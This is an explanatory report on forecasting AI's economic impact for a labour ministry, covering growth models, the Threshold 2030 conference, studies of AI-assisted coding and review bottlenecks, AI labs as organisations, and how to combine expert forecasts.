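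Those who expect explosive growth have a serious reply to arguments from history. Electric motors and computers left most invention to people, but AI may not, in which case a model fitted to past technologies would miss its main effect. Karger and colleagues found that respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to give this reason, expecting scientific breakthroughs to outweigh everything that holds growth back.

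The Anthropic Institute's model includes research, but even in the extreme scenario the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. This is because the model sets research spending as a fixed share of GDP, so when GDP is 32% higher, research effort is too. Ideas accumulate at about 2.0% a year instead of 1.7%.

The same equation gives a very different result if AI does much of the research. If AI multiplied research effort by ten, ideas would at first accumulate ten times as fast, at about 17% a year. The rate would then fall as new ideas became harder to find, and the stock of ideas would settle at about $10^{0.35} \approx 2.2$ times what it would otherwise have been. Korinek and colleagues accept that their estimate is probably a lower bound, because in their model better research never produces better AI.

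However, research has its own bottlenecks. If half of it consists of experiments that AI can't speed up, and both halves are needed in fixed proportion, unlimited AI only doubles the research effort. Ideas would then accumulate at 3.3% a year, not 17%. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which surveys this literature, describes the conditions for explosive growth from automated AI research as demanding.

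The disagreement is about how much of the work AI will remain unable to do. If people still have to do half of it, and displaced workers stay idle, output in the simple economy can at most double. If they have to do 10%, it can rise at most tenfold, and if 1%, a hundredfold. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the same turning point, with growth limited as long as some human work is essential and accelerating once none is.

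Every past technology left people with a large share of the work, which supports the bottleneck view but can't show whether AI will do the same. METR's evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic is a reason to take the reply seriously. But software research can speed up long before medicine or construction does, so planners shouldn't treat the speed-up at Anthropic as evidence of a similar one in the whole economy.

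### Threshold 2030

An earlier exercise produced the same contrast between dramatic scenarios and cautious forecasts. In October 2024, 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters met in Boston for the two-day Threshold 2030 conference. The organisers gave them three scenarios for AI in 2030: improved chatbots that still need direction, systems that beat people at 95% of well-defined tasks, and systems that beat people at all cognitive work.

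Participants first set aside their own expectations and wrote about life in each version. For the most capable AI, some described 40% unemployment and governments paying everyone a basic income. When they later forecast what they actually expected, they predicted 9% fewer programmers, 6% more physicians and a stable share of income for workers by 2030. Unlike the forecasts, the essays assumed very capable AI, so anyone who read only the essays would think the participants expected a much more alarming future than they did.

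They disagreed most openly in a debate about workers' share of income. One side argued that it could rise, because AI would spread slowly and make workers more productive. The other argued that AI was already moving from helping workers to replacing them, so GDP would grow while wages did not. They converged on expecting little change by 2030, partly because the share had stayed fairly flat through earlier upheavals such as the internet, but they remained very unsure about later years.

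The conference's most reusable product may be its cause-and-effect diagrams. Five groups drew them for productivity, the spread of AI, inequality, developing countries and quality of life. The groups tried to start from things anyone can measure. For example, the length of a typical clinical trial depends on regulation and affects how soon AI's medical discoveries raise productivity. A modeller could turn such links into equations, and a ministry could use the measurements as signposts.

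### Working backwards from an outcome

Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, thinks economists should do more of this and make fewer individual predictions. He explained why in June 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI.

Imas said economists have been "famously terrible at forecasting". Two centuries ago David Ricardo came to fear that machines would take the jobs of his day and leave people unemployed. Machines did take those jobs, but people got richer, spent the money on services and found work providing them. Imas doesn't conclude that this will happen again. He recommends using aggregate forecasts, such as those from prediction markets, and having economists instead start from an outcome and use a model to find what would have to be true for it to happen.

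He gave the example of a widely read scenario in which AI destroys so many office jobs that the whole economy shrinks. Imas asked what that would require. AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, so the owners would have to reach a point where they refuse to buy anything more and also refuse to invest the money, even though AI made investment unusually rewarding. Trammell said these conditions were very implausible, and Imas replied that this was the point of the exercise.

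Working backwards also shows which data are missing. Imas says that nobody has good figures on how demand responds to prices, the $\eta$ that determines what happens to the lawyers, or on which jobs are appearing and disappearing. Nobody knows how much extra people would pay to have a person involved, either. In one of his experiments, buyers valued a unique art print much more if a person had made it than if AI had. The price fell a lot when the artist made 500 copies. If many customers also value having a human doctor or teacher, some jobs will survive even when AI can do every part of them.

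This is close to the ministry's search for the conditions in which its plan fails, and it depends on the model in the same way. The Anthropic Institute's model, for example, can't produce a recession caused by laid-off workers spending less, so it can't show what one would require. Even if Imas is right that lasting decline is improbable while technology advances, a short slump could still fill the ministry's plan.

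Trammell agrees that the future "could go either way", but still gives a central prediction. He suggests that someone in medieval Mongolia might have expected people to tire of horses, yurts and yogurt and spend their extra wealth on singers. Instead, people kept inventing new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Trammell expects the same to happen with AI, so that most spending goes to machine-made goods. He may be wrong, but his reasoning gives a planner grounds for preparing more for one outcome than another.

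Imas can't avoid such judgements either. Calling the conditions for a shrinking economy improbable is a forecast, and the prediction markets he favours produce only forecasts. His argument is better understood as advice to forecast the conditions that decide an outcome, such as how much customers will pay for a human doctor, and not only the date of AGI. A planner still needs some dates. The ministry needs eighteen months to change its entry rule, and it can't tell from a list of the conditions for mass unemployment whether it has that long.

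## What organisational researchers add

The number of people AI displaces depends partly on how fast firms adopt it, and the Anthropic Institute's modellers had to assume a rate of adoption for 2030. Organisational researchers study adoption directly, looking at who uses a new tool, how the work around it changes, and what stops a gain in one job from reaching the customer. They can ask similar questions about the companies that build AI and the groups that forecast it.

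### Faster coding, slower shipping

Software firms adopted AI early and keep detailed records, which makes them the easiest to study. A developer submits a change to a program as a "pull request", which colleagues usually review before merging.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 active developers were each submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

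He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. To allow for company-wide trends, they also looked at developers at the same company whose AI use didn't change in those months. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and output then grew with use to about 1.5 times its original level. The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at once in early 2026, and the data can't show how much of it AI caused.

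Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited use and had a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code but by only 12% in code from before 2022, and that smaller increase could be due to chance. The researchers therefore treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) asked whether the extra code reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete and AI agents.

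| Measure | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

The estimate for releases includes nothing from autonomous agents, since they can't publish a release. The data also exclude software that firms write for internal use and provide little information about quality.

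App stores show a similar pattern. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise. The extra apps may be worse, or customers may have no time for them.

### How review becomes the bottleneck

Suppose that writing takes 60% of the work on a finished change and review takes 40%. If AI makes writing $k$ times as fast, output rises by a factor of

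$$\frac{1}{0.6/k + 0.4}.$$

With $k$ at 3, output rises to 1.7 times its original level, and even instant writing would raise it to only 2.5 times. But if the firm also halves the time spent on review, a $k$ of 3 is enough to reach 2.5 times.

The company that He and colleagues studied did cut human review. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also became less thorough, leaving written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss flaws that take years to cause trouble.

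Demirer and colleagues estimated how much of a gain survives each stage, using the data on autocomplete. If the input from one stage grows by a factor of $A$ and people's effort at the next stage stays the same, the output of that next stage grows by

$$\left(0.75A^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}.$$

There are five such steps between lines of code and releases. Autocomplete more than tripled the lines of code, for which the formula gives 9.1% more releases, close to the 10% Demirer and colleagues observed. Even unlimited code would give only 9.5%. This ceiling applies to tools that only write code. Agents that work alongside a developer also help with later steps, such as preparing pull requests, and their effect on releases was about twice as large.

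### Finding uses for AI

Firms also have to discover where AI is useful. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a field experiment that gave 515 startups AI access and technical training. A randomly chosen group also saw case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended general workshops on running a business.

The firms that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the other firms and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The largest gains went to the top tenth of firms, so a typical startup's gain was probably smaller. The firms that saw the case studies didn't want more staff than the others did. This matters to the labour ministry because layoff notices wouldn't reveal growth without extra hiring.

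Findings from established companies are less dramatic. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of such research, cites an analysis of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, which found that 11% had deeply integrated AI into their business processes. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that companies with deeper adoption didn't consistently have higher revenue per employee. The companies differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show what effect AI had.

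Counting the firms that have adopted AI also misses much of the change. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) examined OpenAI's records of its ChatGPT product for businesses. The amount of text the product generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about half of the growth came from firms that already had it. Longer answers would raise this figure even if people asked no more questions. All five researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors.

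### Which ranges to change

These findings narrow some ranges in an exploratory model and widen others.

| Input | Evidence | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between a firm's push to use AI and a large gain | Ten months at a firm with unusual advantages | Delays from about a year upwards |
| Share of the gain in coding that reaches the product | A 30% rise in releases against a 180% rise in commits, or one-sixth | From one-sixth to all of it, because agents are taking over later stages |
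| Elasticity of substitution between AI's output and people's effort | 0.25 in software | Values below the Anthropic Institute's 0.5 |
| Use of AI | Half of the growth came from existing users | Separate ranges for the number of firms and the use in each |

In the simple economy where AI does half the tasks and displaced workers stay idle, unlimited AI doubles output if the elasticity is 0.5, but raises it by only 26% if the elasticity is 0.25. A figure from software may not hold for the whole economy, so the ministry should add it to the range rather than replace the range.

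The evidence is less useful for narrowing $T$, the number of years that displacement takes. One firm transformed its output in under a year, so the ministry can't rule out five years on the grounds that firms change slowly. It also can't rule out 20 years, because few large companies have integrated AI deeply so far.

The two software studies also disagree about why the gains grow. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose with accumulated use, and AI users didn't pull ahead of non-users after any of three new models came out. Few non-users were left by then, so the comparison is weak. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain among early users of the coding agent Claude Code levelled off, then rose sharply when a better model arrived.

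If the gains come from practice, firms will progress at different speeds and job losses will probably be spread out over time. If they come from new models, many firms could make large gains in the same few months, and the ministry's assumption that job losses come steadily would be more likely to fail. The ministry should keep a version of its exploratory model for each explanation.

### AI developers as organisations

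Forecasts of AI progress depend on how a few companies behave, and outsiders can't study those companies as closely as He and colleagues studied theirs. Most of the public evidence comes from single incidents, but it still casts doubt on several assumptions forecasters make.

A common assumption is that a lab will use its best model for its own research at once. At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers started using new models some time after release, as the company rolled them out. An AI lab has more reason to hurry and doesn't depend on an outside supplier, but security checks, a shortage of computing power or researchers' habits could still delay it. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a three-month delay means that researchers work with models whose task length is 26% below the best model's. If it doubles every three and a half months,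 the gap is 45%. Delays inside a lab therefore matter more when progress is fast.

A lab may use a model for months before releasing it, so outsiders learn about it late. An organisational researcher with access to a lab could record when each model finished training, when the lab's researchers started using it and when customers could use it. Forecasters could then use these dates to estimate a range for the delay instead of guessing.

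Forecasters also rely on the scores that companies publish. Sarma and colleagues describe two cases in which competition and secrecy made scores hard to interpret. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's results. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking but released a substantially different version. A signpost should therefore use scores from outside evaluators, who often get lower results than the developers report.

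Spending is another doubtful signal. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a strong sign that the industry expects rapid progress, but add that a company may spend because falling behind a rival would be catastrophic. Suppose falling behind would cost a company $500 billion and new data centres costing $50 billion would prevent it. By the break-even test, building them is worthwhile if the company sees more than a 10% chance of a race it could lose. A company that builds them therefore takes rapid progress seriously but may still think it unlikely.

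Competition also discourages companies from reporting how much of their research AI does. A company that is the only one to report this may help its rivals and attract regulators' attention, even if everyone would be better off with shared figures. Sarma and colleagues suggest an agreement to share them, arranged by the industry alone or with a government's help. Without one, a government that uses automated research as a signpost has to infer its extent from indirect evidence.

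Many safety commitments assume that people will check what AI produces. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappears when the calculation weights contributors instead of pull requests. Among "fleet operators", whose work is the most automated, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they used AI agents, so automation probably explains only part of the difference. Companies may review the private code behind their main models more strictly.

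Sarma and colleagues report that independent evaluators and government AI institutes lack the resources to keep pace with the leading developers. A model in which the government responds when AI crosses a threshold should therefore include the time it takes someone to notice the crossing, and some runs in which nobody notices.

### Who makes the forecast

Averaging many forecasts works well when the forecasters make different mistakes. If $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is $\rho$, their average is as good as that of

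$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. Twenty computer scientists with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.9 independent ones. Replace ten of them with equally accurate economists whose errors are unrelated to theirs, and the group is worth 3.6. Real economists read some of the same news, so the improvement would be smaller.

This is a reason to accept Sarma and colleagues' call for economists and organisational researchers to join a field that computer scientists dominate. Sarma and colleagues suggest that exploratory modelling and assumption-based planning could supplement the existing methods. They would also bring in historians of technology, cognitive scientists and people who study complex systems.

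A mixed group shouldn't give everyone's opinion equal weight on every question. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks by the widest margin, and did so again in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. The researchers' forecasts of benchmarks therefore deserve extra weight, but that result isn't evidence of how well they forecast hiring.

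Sarma and colleagues also prefer structured disagreement to consensus, so that decision-makers can see whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. Suppose two of the ministry's advisers disagree about doubling the plan. Each should write down their estimates and reasons before they talk, so that neither copies the other. If they differ about how long people now take to find work, the ministry can collect better data. If they differ about whether employers can hire only a limited number of displaced people, it can run both models. If one cares more about cost and the other about people without income, more data won't help, and the minister has to choose.

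### Why organisations ignore what they commission

Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts rarely show how a decision would change the outcome. Asking forecasters to predict the outcome under each policy would fix that.

Better questions won't help if nobody has to act on the answers. According to the study that Chermack and colleagues summarise, the large Australian companies whose climate scenarios rarely led to visible changes were treating a reporting requirement as "box-ticking". Such a company can publish its scenarios without changing any decision. Some companies also hire consultants to do the work, so their own managers may learn little from it.

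Planners at NASA's Johnson Space Center deliberately chose scenario writers from outside the leadership. This probably made it easier for the writers to imagine private companies carrying astronauts, but it also gave the leaders little stake in the result. The leaders rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. The case study attributes the rejection to the centre's past success, its culture and the distribution of power within it.

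The ministry could keep the outside writers but involve its leaders earlier. Before the work starts, the minister would name the decision it is meant to inform, when that decision will be made and which official must respond in writing. Sarma and colleagues similarly expect that someone senior will have to direct the use of forecasts in planning, because it rarely happens by itself.

### When AI agents do the work

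Sceptics can object that all this research describes organisations of people. Firms have managers, handovers and reviews because people have limited time and knowledge. A firm made up mostly of AI agents might not need them, so past delays would be a poor guide.

Some evidence supports this. He and colleagues' company moved much of its review to AI within months. Demirer and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving closer to the finished product as AI improves. Chatterji and colleagues cite research which found that startups built around AI are smaller and have fewer layers of management than comparable firms. One startup in the field experiment rebuilt its dispatching, scheduling, bookkeeping and debt collection as a chain of AI modules, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

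But some bottlenecks lie outside the firm. AI agents can't give customers more hours to try new apps. When a firm stops reviewing code, it may have found that the checks were unnecessary, or it may just be taking more risk. A few months of flat reversal rates aren't enough to tell which.

New firms could also displace workers at firms that never adopt AI. Suppose startups built around AI take a fifth of all sales from older firms over six years, and the older firms cut a fifth of their jobs as a result. By the ministry's formula, 3.3% of the workforce would be out of work if job searches last a year, and 6.7% if they last two. The ministry could not foresee this from a survey of AI use at the older firms. It should therefore keep two rival models, one in which established firms adopt AI at the pace of past technologies and one in which new firms replace them, and track how many people work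 at firms less than five years old.

### Dividing the work in a mixed team

For its next review, the ministry could divide the work like this.

| Input | Who supplies it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do, and how fast it is improving | Machine-learning researchers and forecasters with good records | Evaluators who don't work for an AI company |
| How much firms use AI, and how long changes take | Organisational researchers | The national statistics office, using surveys and payroll records |
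| Job searches, wages and customers' demand | Economists | Job-centre staff, who see which vacancies people can actually fill |
| How long the ministry takes to respond | Officials who run the plan | Front-line staff, in a rehearsal |
| The code and the runs | A modeller | A second modeller, who works out several cases by hand |
| What counts as failure | The minister, after hearing from unions, employers and the finance ministry | Parliament |

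Each supplier should give a range, the evidence for it and an observation that would change it. The checker, ideally from another field, should try to describe a plausible future outside the range. If the two can't agree, the modeller runs both versions and reports whether the choice of plan changes. If it doesn't, the team can leave the disagreement unresolved and move on to another input.

The team also needs a chair who has no favourite model and can get a meeting with the minister. One of the ministry's officials should learn to run the model, so the ministry can change a range the week new evidence appears instead of commissioning another study.
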